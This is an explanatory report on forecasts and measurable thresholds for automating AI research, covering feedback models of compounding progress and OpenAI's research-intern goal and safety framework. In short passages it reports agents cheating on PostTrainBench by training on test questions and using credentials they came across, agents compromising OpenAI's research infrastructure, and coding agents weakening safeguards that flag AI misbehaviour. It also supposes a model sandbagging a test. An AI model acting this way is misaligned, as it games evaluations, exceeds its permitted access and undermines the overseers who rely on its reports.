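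Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, finds this much too fast. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was 50 years. Six years earlier, he had written about sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects humanoid robots to be harder because they need dexterous hands and have to work for years without expensive repairs. He also pointed out that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in its workers' heads and not in any textbook.

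Cotra replied that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on whatever is limiting chip production. Lee agreed about the incentive. The disagreement about hardware is harder to settle, because measuring a robot's reliability over several years takes several years.

They also discussed how many people an AI-run economy would still need. Cotra thought a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots could plausibly be enough, while Lee guessed it would take tens of millions of people. This number may be more useful than adequacy for tracking production, since it can fall gradually long before it reaches zero.

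### Clark's forecast and his evidence

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and head of its research institute, chose a single end point. In *Import AI 455*, the May 2026 issue of his newsletter, he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave 30% for 2027 and didn't expect it in 2026. These numbers imply about a 43% chance (0.3/0.7) that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

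Clark based the forecast mainly on public information, most of it test results. He acknowledged that every benchmark has flaws and asked readers to look at the overall trend.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Latest result Clark cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Resolve real issues in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| CORE-Bench (hardest tasks) | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
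| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training task | Make a small model's training code run faster | 2.9 times faster (May 2025) | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small models with further training | – | 25–28%, against 51% for human teams (April 2026) |

For comparison, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code in Anthropic's task four times faster. Clark also cited the growth in METR's time horizons from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Agents had begun to manage other agents, and in one small Anthropic experiment a team of agents beat a human-designed baseline on an AI safety problem.

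Nearly all of this concerns writing code and running experiments. Clark concluded that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it wasn't yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. His forecast therefore depends on an argument about how the field advances. Occasionally somebody has an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but mostly researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. If so, even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly.

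Creativity was also his reason for not expecting the end point in 2027. In May, there was little evidence that AI had it. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. But in July, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* included an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In *Import AI 480*, Clark wrote that it was fast becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge. The newer evidence only partly weakens his case against 2027, because proofs are much easier to check than research directions.

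### Replies to Clark

*Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, a reply on Substack, puts the chance below 10% but accepts that it could happen by 2036. Its main objection is that automating many parts of AI engineering is different from running the whole process, which includes allocating scarce computing power, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding whether a new model can be trusted. It also draws the opposite lesson from PostTrainBench, where some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded models that others had already trained, or used credentials they came across. An agent that cheats like this while building its successor could report an improvement that isn't real, and the next generation would inherit the problem.

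The reply also argues that chips, power and data centres will limit how fast AI can improve itself, however good it is at research. This is a better objection to a very fast takeoff than to Clark's forecast, since a company could have an AI carry out one training run on chips the company already owns.

Wiblin's doubts are about reliability. By METR's rule of thumb, if a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle third, but a company can't remove its staff while AI always fails at a third of the work. He also notes that as AI takes over coding, coding makes up less and less of what the staff do.

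Ryan Greenblatt, whose comments changed Newman's mind about *AI 2027*, holds a view between Clark's and that of the Substack reply. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%, and called his guesses unstable. Much of the increase was based on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, so it is weaker evidence about the parts of research that Clark was unsure of.

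### Could anyone remove the people?

To test whether AI research had reached adequacy, a company would have to send its researchers home for weeks or months and see whether the agents kept making progress. Cotra concedes that nobody would do this when the agents were only barely good enough. A holiday wouldn't be a fair test, because agents can spend a week on tasks that people set before leaving. A company could give a small project to agents alone, but success there might not carry over to a frontier model.

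Testing for parity requires measuring how much a company would lose without AI and how much it would lose without its staff. A company can estimate the first by switching off AI for some teams and seeing how much they slow down, but measuring the second is impractical. Supremacy would be easier to spot, since companies would make more progress without people and would have a commercial reason to remove them. But a company might keep people for legal or safety reasons, and outsiders could miss the milestone as a result.

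Clark's end point looks simpler because one demonstration would settle it, but he describes it in more than one way. At the start of his essay, he describes it both as something that "happens" and as a system that "could plausibly" build its successor. Such a system might exist without anyone trying this. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described telling an AI to "make a better version of yourself" and the AI doing so completely autonomously. That would be a clear test if a company ran it. A commenter on *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?* doubted that Anthropic ever would, and asked how anyone could then tell whether AI had reached this point. Clark expects an earlier proof of concept with a smaller model, which outsiders could examine.

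The ambiguity also makes it hard to say how much Clark and Cotra disagree. An AI that built a slightly better successor without help, but took far longer than a human team, would meet Clark's definition. That is close to what Cotra calls adequacy, which she also expects by about 2028. But Clark writes of crossing a Rubicon into a future that is almost impossible to forecast, which sounds more like parity or supremacy. If he means either of those, his forecast is around two years earlier than hers.

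A single end point also misses changes that happen while people are still involved. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026, but the answer to Clark's question would still be "not yet". Cotra expects a massive acceleration at parity, when firing the human researchers would still set research back.

Clark and his colleagues describe intermediate steps elsewhere. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by his institute in June, divides the company's history into a period of work without AI, followed by periods of work with chatbots, coding agents and autonomous agents. The next period is "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?". In an October lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, Clark said that the singularity had arrived. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he described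 a future in which one human scientist leads hundreds or thousands of AI scientists. That future falls short of his own end point because a person is still in charge.

Clark says that if the end point hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods, which only human invention can fix. But the delay could also be due to a shortage of chips or a developer's refusal to let the AI work alone. Missing a single end point wouldn't show which explanation was right. Evidence on Cotra's earlier thresholds would help, because a company that had passed parity but kept its researchers for safety reasons would be in a very different position from one whose agents still got stuck within weeks.

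## A threshold defined by feedback: when improvements compound

Clark and Cotra define their milestones by what would happen if people stopped doing AI research. Other researchers ask whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, which could happen while people still do much of the work.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is used for both ideas, which causes confusion. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October workshop where Conitzer's group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon had to ask whether the phrase covers a much faster process in which people still do some of the steps. Conitzer thinks such a process already exists.

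*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) proposes a threshold that a research process crosses when improvements start to compound, whether or not people are involved. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, treats self-improvement as a property of the whole process, including its staff, computers and testing procedures. The threshold need not fall at any particular level of AI ability.

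### The compounding condition

Burtsev's model has four main quantities:

- The gain is how much a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- The transmitted share is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Burtsev calls it operational closure.
- Hardening is how much more difficult further progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas.
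- The delay is how long an improvement takes to come back as higher research productivity.

Improvements compound if

gain × transmitted share / hardening > 1.

The ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above one and dies out when it is below one.

Suppose that making AI 1% better at research would raise research productivity by 1.5%, and that each 1% of progress makes further progress 1% harder. If 80% of the gain reaches the next system, the ratio of that gain to the added difficulty is 1.2. If failed tests and slow reviews cut that share to 50%, the ratio is 0.75, even though the model is the same. This share is different from autonomy. It can be higher at a company where people check and adopt the AI's work efficiently than at one where an autonomous system's work keeps failing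 its tests.

A simplified example shows why it matters whether the ratio is above one. An AI system raises research productivity by 10%, and each later development cycle adds a gain equal to the previous gain times the ratio. All figures are percentages of the original productivity.

| Cycle | Gain at a ratio of 0.8 | Total | Gain at a ratio of 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
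| 2 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 29.5 | 17.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 33.6 | 20.7 | 74.4 |

With a ratio of 0.8, the total levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points, while with a ratio of 1.2 it grows without limit. But after two cycles the totals are only 18 and 22, so a company that had just crossed the threshold could easily mistake compounding for ordinary progress. In Burtsev's own, more complicated model, the ratio changes over time, and the lead from a one-off improvement fades if the ratio stays below one.

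The delay limits how fast gains can compound. With a ratio of 1.2 and a half-year cycle, they can grow by at most 44% a year, however much the company spends. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise the limit to 107%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that, in models of AI progress, ability can become infinite on a finite date only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero, although growth can still be extremely fast without this.

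In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, extra money, chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress is poor evidence of compounding. Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios in which, without feedback, AI would take 24 years to reach human-level general intelligence and 96 to reach superintelligence. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the most extreme scenario, superintelligence arrives after five years, less than six months after human-level AI. The scenarios aren't forecasts, because Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys but chose the strength of the feedback himself, which nobody has estimated.

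Compounding can also stop. As easy ideas run out, hardening rises and the ratio falls back below one. A new kind of AI might then open up more ideas and restart compounding. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect explosive growth to slow into an S-shaped curve at some point, but say nobody knows when.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 on their own, but each also gains 0.4 points of productivity for every point the other gains. If both gain 10 points, each then gains 7 more from its own work and 4 from its rival's, or 11 in total. Improvements compound across the two companies even though they wouldn't at either one alone, so an assessment of a single company would miss the effect.

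### Returns to research effort

Economists study the same feedback through the returns to research effort, usually written *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Tom Davidson and his co-authors, who have done much of this work, usually ask what would happen if AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but further improvements also take more effort to find. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if *r* is above one, and progress slows if it is below one. When AI does all the research and improvements take effect at once, Burtsev's condition is the same as *r* > 1.

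Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Davidson and Clark, use estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They start from an estimate that better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. With the average of the three estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take

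4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress. It also uses an average that implies doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most of these models assume that doubling the number of researchers at most doubles the speed of progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With that limit and the same *r*, the calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17.

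The estimates of *r* are uncertain, and for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below one. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

People still do part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback is today. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points.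 If AI also made the company's engineers four times as productive, as a staff survey suggested, then each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is too high, so the true value is probably lower.

This is less reassuring than it seems. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. If the whole fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, the effect would be 19% a point. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. One estimate they cite is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed.

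Cunningham and colleagues also think Good was too sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

Full automation may not be necessary either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a research process in which people always do some of the tasks, though a shrinking share. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if the share of tasks AI can do and the work it does per unit of computing power both grow fast enough. If the share grows too slowly, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks.

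For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return like *r*, which must be above one. His main estimate is 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of simulations. His efficiency estimate is towards the low end of the published estimates he lists, which run from Ege Erdil and two co-authors' 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

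### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If millions of AI researchers share one company's chips, each can test very little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how well extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power, for example through better-designed experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, extra researchers remain useful when chips are scarce, and compounding depends on the returns to research. If it is below one, the supply of chips caps research, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could have caused the explosion,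 which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate fell to about zero when they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, because those experiments became more expensive as models grew. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

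The data are too limited to show which answer is right. There are only 27 annual observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They based this on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The fraction is also hard to reconcile with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

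The main reply to the compute objection is that experiments can be small. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and that AI might get better at this. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off advantage like this doesn't remove the ceiling. Researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments as the AI workforce grew.

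Small experiments can also give misleading results. The transformer design greatly improves large models but helps small ones relatively little, so a company that ran only small tests might have underrated it.

Computing power may also grow, because better AI brings in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but expect it to be slower than the software loop. As Davidson noted, METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is already evidence against the strongest versions of the compute objection.

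### Measuring the feedback

Burtsev writes that current evaluations don't show how an improvement in AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. Benchmarks measure that ability, and staff surveys compare working with AI to working without it. His ratio depends on how much more a slightly better model would add to productivity. AI could quadruple a company's productivity and still leave the ratio below one if the next model adds little. A single progress multiplier, such as those *AI 2027* gives its milestones, therefore doesn't show whether improvements compound.

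Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit of extra ability with a randomised trial. A company with a new model could give it to a random half of its teams and keep the others on the old one for a development cycle. The difference in their progress would give an estimate of the gain. The company could then count how many of the extra improvements made it into the next system, which would help estimate the transmitted share. The trial would sacrifice some progress, since half the teams would work without the best model. Teams also share code, so those with the old model would benefit indirectly from the new one.

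Hardening is more difficult to measure. A company would have to compare how much effort similar-sized improvements took in successive generations of models, even though AI would be changing how much an hour of effort could achieve.

Some useful figures would be easier to get. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would provide some evidence on the compute question without an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and they want companies to publish it. Tadepalli would start with how quickly AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, and in his model the rate alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty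 about whether an explosion happens.

### What ability thresholds miss

If the feedback view is right, a model's test scores can't show whether improvements compound. A company could raise its ratio by dropping a slow review step or getting more of its AI's ideas into the next system, and could make gains compound faster by shortening its training runs, all without changing the model's scores. Tadepalli's results suggest that reducing running costs could matter more than adding new abilities, and tests that ignore cost wouldn't detect the reduction. Conversely, a model could pass every test of research ability at a company where a shortage of experiments keeps the ratio below one.

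Even so, the ratio can't replace ability thresholds today. No company can estimate it well enough to act on it, and by the time compounding was obvious, there might be little time left to respond. A ratio below one also wouldn't prove that a company was safe, because progress could still outpace its safety work. Ability tests remain the more practical early warning, but a company that relies on them should reassess the risk whenever it trains a new model or makes a major change to how it uses one in research.

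## OpenAI's dated goals: a research intern, then a researcher

OpenAI describes its progress partly by comparing its systems to people in particular jobs, which are much easier to explain than a feedback ratio. It has attached dates to two of these comparisons.

OpenAI's earlier scale, which it showed its staff in July 2024, had five levels of progress towards AGI but no dates. Bloomberg reproduced the document, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed the definitions. PYMNTS, a business news site, relayed further details from Bloomberg's report.

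1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents can take actions, and can spend several days acting for a user.
4. Innovators can help with inventions.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organization.

At the time, OpenAI believed it was at Level 1 and approaching Level 2. Its leaders could still change the levels in response to feedback from employees, investors and the board, according to Quartz.

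The levels measure different things: how well Reasoners solve problems, how long Agents can work, how valuable Innovators' output is, and how much human labour Organizations could replace. A company therefore needn't reach them in order. In 2026, OpenAI's models produced new mathematics, which fits Level 4, while its research agents still couldn't finish most day-long tasks unaided, which is well short of Level 3. The scale also doesn't specify a success rate. An agent that finishes one three-day job in twenty fits the Level 3 description of acting for a user over several days, but few users would rely on it.

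Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI belonged on the scale. OpenAI had long defined AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, a definition that matches none of the five levels. *Misnaming and other issues*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the higher levels describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI, since no single person can do the work of an organization.

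For AI research, the top two levels are too far apart. An AI that suggests one useful experiment has arguably helped with an invention, which is enough for the lower level. The higher level requires an AI that can do the work of an organization, so it could run OpenAI without any staff. The scale has no levels in between, where most of the path from assistance to full automation lies.

### Two jobs and two deadlines

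In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that he also called these goals the core thrust of the company's research. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) describes the 2028 researcher as fully automated.

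The job titles don't define what would count as meeting either goal, and later accounts supplied different criteria. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published the following month, OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By that account, the intern and the researcher differ in the importance of their discoveries.

Other accounts emphasised how independently the systems would work. In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* described an intern that could tackle specific research problems independently and "end-to-end", followed in 2028 by a system of many agents making discoveries without human intervention. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, which drew on MIT Technology Review, also predicted that the intern would run experiments and analyse data autonomously.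 Both accounts are second-hand, so the emphasis may be the writers' rather than OpenAI's.

The 2028 goal seems to have become more modest. According to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that they expected AI to do "a significant fraction" of the company's research alongside people. They reportedly added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Tokenfeed is a jokey, fairly weak source, but OpenAI's own September 2026 post also describes a researcher that works under human supervision.

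The difference matters for anyone using the goal as a forecast. An AI that does a significant fraction of the research might not meet Cotra's adequacy threshold, because the work could still stop if the people left, while a fully automated researcher would have to be well past that threshold.

### How OpenAI judged the intern goal

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition also requires less independence than the March accounts had described, since people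 direct the system.

Much of the evidence concerned how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Agents' total running time had passed human working time during the summer and reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday.

Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* against reading this figure as a threefold gain in productivity, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. An outside estimate from the spring in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6 times.

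The fall in requests for human help is better evidence. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. This suggests that agents had taken over some of the work colleagues used to do, although researchers may also ask an agent first simply because it answers immediately.

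Only the success rates are directly relevant to the definition. OpenAI sampled a random 2% of conversations from January to July 2026, according to the discussion of its announcement on the forum LessWrong. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person, leaving out those with an uncertain outcome, and found that success rates had generally risen.

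Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 have no clear outcome. Counting only the clear outcomes gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The excluded tasks are also unlikely to be typical, because coding tasks have clear outcomes more often than tasks such as interpreting an experiment. The published rates are therefore probably better evidence about engineering than about judgement.

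OpenAI also didn't specify how often agents had to succeed, how much direction they could receive, or how many kinds of task they had to cover. The text of the announcement gives a figure for only one length of task, four to eight hours, and over half of the successes at that length needed human intervention. A few days of work is at least twice as long. The definition is easy to meet if read literally, because a system that has completed a handful of three-day tasks with plenty of help can carry out such tasks under human direction.

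Some readers on LessWrong found the charts confusing. One asked why two of them showed different success rates, and was told that one showed individual months while the other averaged January to July. An OpenAI employee who had joined the previous week asked which charts did more harm than good and what else the company should measure. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), a walk-through on a Korean developer forum, was more favorable. It noted that AI companies often announce that their research is getting faster but rarely publish what agents cost per researcher or how often they succeed.

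Reaching the goal didn't commit OpenAI to anything, because its safety framework uses separate thresholds, called High and Critical. On the same day, though, Pachocki published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### The November figures

In November, OpenAI published a second set of measurements, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This time it estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention, which is a better measure of autonomy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two task lengths.

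| Estimated human time | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with September's. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that agents consistently finish 60% of simple tasks and 20% of hard ones. If a tenth of their tasks are simple, they finish 24% overall. If researchers learn what agents are good at and 65% of the tasks become simple, the rate rises to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved.

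The published rates could also understate the improvement if the tasks within each time band became harder. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level work. OpenAI could separate improvement in the models from changes in the tasks by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

The November figures can be used to make a rough estimate of how often agents could complete the tasks in the intern definition unaided. In October, the success rate fell by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%, when the length of the task doubled. If it kept falling by the same proportion with each further doubling, agents would complete unaided about 20% of tasks that last two to four working days, up from 4% by the same calculation for March.

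Based on independent tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, whereas OpenAI's agents finished just under half of real tasks lasting only two to four hours. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since researchers' requests are messier than test tasks and may depend on context the agent doesn't have.

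OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they would give up to keep their agents. The median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents. The real effect on output is probably smaller, because team members partly duplicate each other's work, so losing four out of ten would reduce output by less than 40%. A hypothetical question is weak evidence, but 40% is far less than a company would give up for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, which is all its software engineers.

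Usage was growing much faster. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher. The median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September, though EconoTimes notes that some of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

The November report also includes a measure labelled OpenAI ECI, apparently an internal counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI had earlier published an internal self-improvement index with its model GPT-5.6. A rising index can show that new models beat old ones on the chosen tasks. But outsiders would need to know the tasks, their weights and how human researchers score before they could match a score to the ability of an intern or a researcher.

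### Whether a job title can mark a stage

Calling a system an "intern" implies very little about how well it works unaided, because interns have supervisors and aren't expected to finish a three-day task without asking a question. The title is compatible with a success rate of 5%, 35% or 80% on day-long tasks without help. It does imply that the system saves more time than it takes to direct and check. OpenAI could measure this by comparing the time researchers spend on a delegated task with the time they would have needed to do it themselves.

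Job titles are more informative about people than about AI because human skills tend to occur together. An intern who can diagnose a failing training run can probably also write ordinary code, remember last week's instructions and notice when a request makes no sense. A manager can infer all this from a short interview, but the same inference fails for AI. If the pass mark were 50% unaided, OpenAI's agents would be well past it at monitoring training runs and only halfway to it at writing code for running models. Their overall result would depend on which tasks researchers gave them.

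In some respects, OpenAI's systems are already beyond an intern. In October, the company released a batch of new mathematical results from an internal model, and few interns could have produced any of them. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

AI has also started to contribute ideas. When OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would keep their advantage over AI in coming up with ideas. Staff still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", so this family of systems can't yet reliably do all of an intern's job, even though it can do some of a researcher's.

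The definition does not cover trust, although an employer assumes that an intern won't break into the company's systems. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training. In October, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Both incidents affect how much research work a company can safely hand over to agents, though neither contradicts the claim that agents can carry out research tasks.

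A set of success rates would be more useful than a title such as "research intern". For the September announcement, OpenAI used a list from Epoch AI to sort its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It could report how often the agents succeed unaided in each phase and at each task length, and include the uncertain cases. These rates would distinguish an agent that is strong at running experiments but weak at deciding which to run from one with the opposite profile, even if their averages were the same.

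The researcher goal needs this more than the intern goal did, because deciding what to work on is a large part of a researcher's value and can't be tested quickly. OpenAI could, for example, let agents choose and carry out a set of month-long projects, let people do the same with equal computing power, and ask judges who don't know which is which to compare the results. It would have to fix the number of projects, the permitted human help and the pass mark in advance. In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards the March 2028 goal without setting any of these terms.

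## Research-automation thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Unlike OpenAI's dated goals, the thresholds in its safety framework require the company to act when a model reaches them. To tie safeguards to a stage of research automation, a company defines a dangerous level of ability, picks tests that should give early warning of it, decides from the results whether a model has reached it, and, if so, applies safeguards it chose in advance.

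Each step can go wrong. Suppose a company defines the dangerous level as the ability to do a research engineer's job, and tests for it by checking whether a model can fix 35 out of 40 software bugs. A model could pass without being able to do the whole job, because fixing bugs is easier than the rest of it, or fail because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The people who interpret the score work for the company, which wants to use the model. Even if they agree that the model has reached the level, the company may not have worked out which safeguards would be enough.

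### High and Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a companion document in May 2026 on new laws in California and the European Union.

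A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers as much as if each of them had gained a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold measures impact in human labour, so if OpenAI had 500 researchers, a High model would help them about as much as 500 good engineers would.

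The High threshold for self-improvement serves mostly as advance notice. OpenAI reasons that self-improvement may be starting to speed up at this point, so its big investments in safety research, operations and security should be well under way. The specific requirement is security controls that make the model harder to steal. The High threshold for cybersecurity requires more, including safeguards against the model misbehaving when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. The framework has no such requirement for self-improvement, which is odd, since a model that does AI research will do most of it inside the company.

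OpenAI describes a Critical model as "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)" and gives two indicators, either of which is enough:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and that this pace lasts for several months.

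At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

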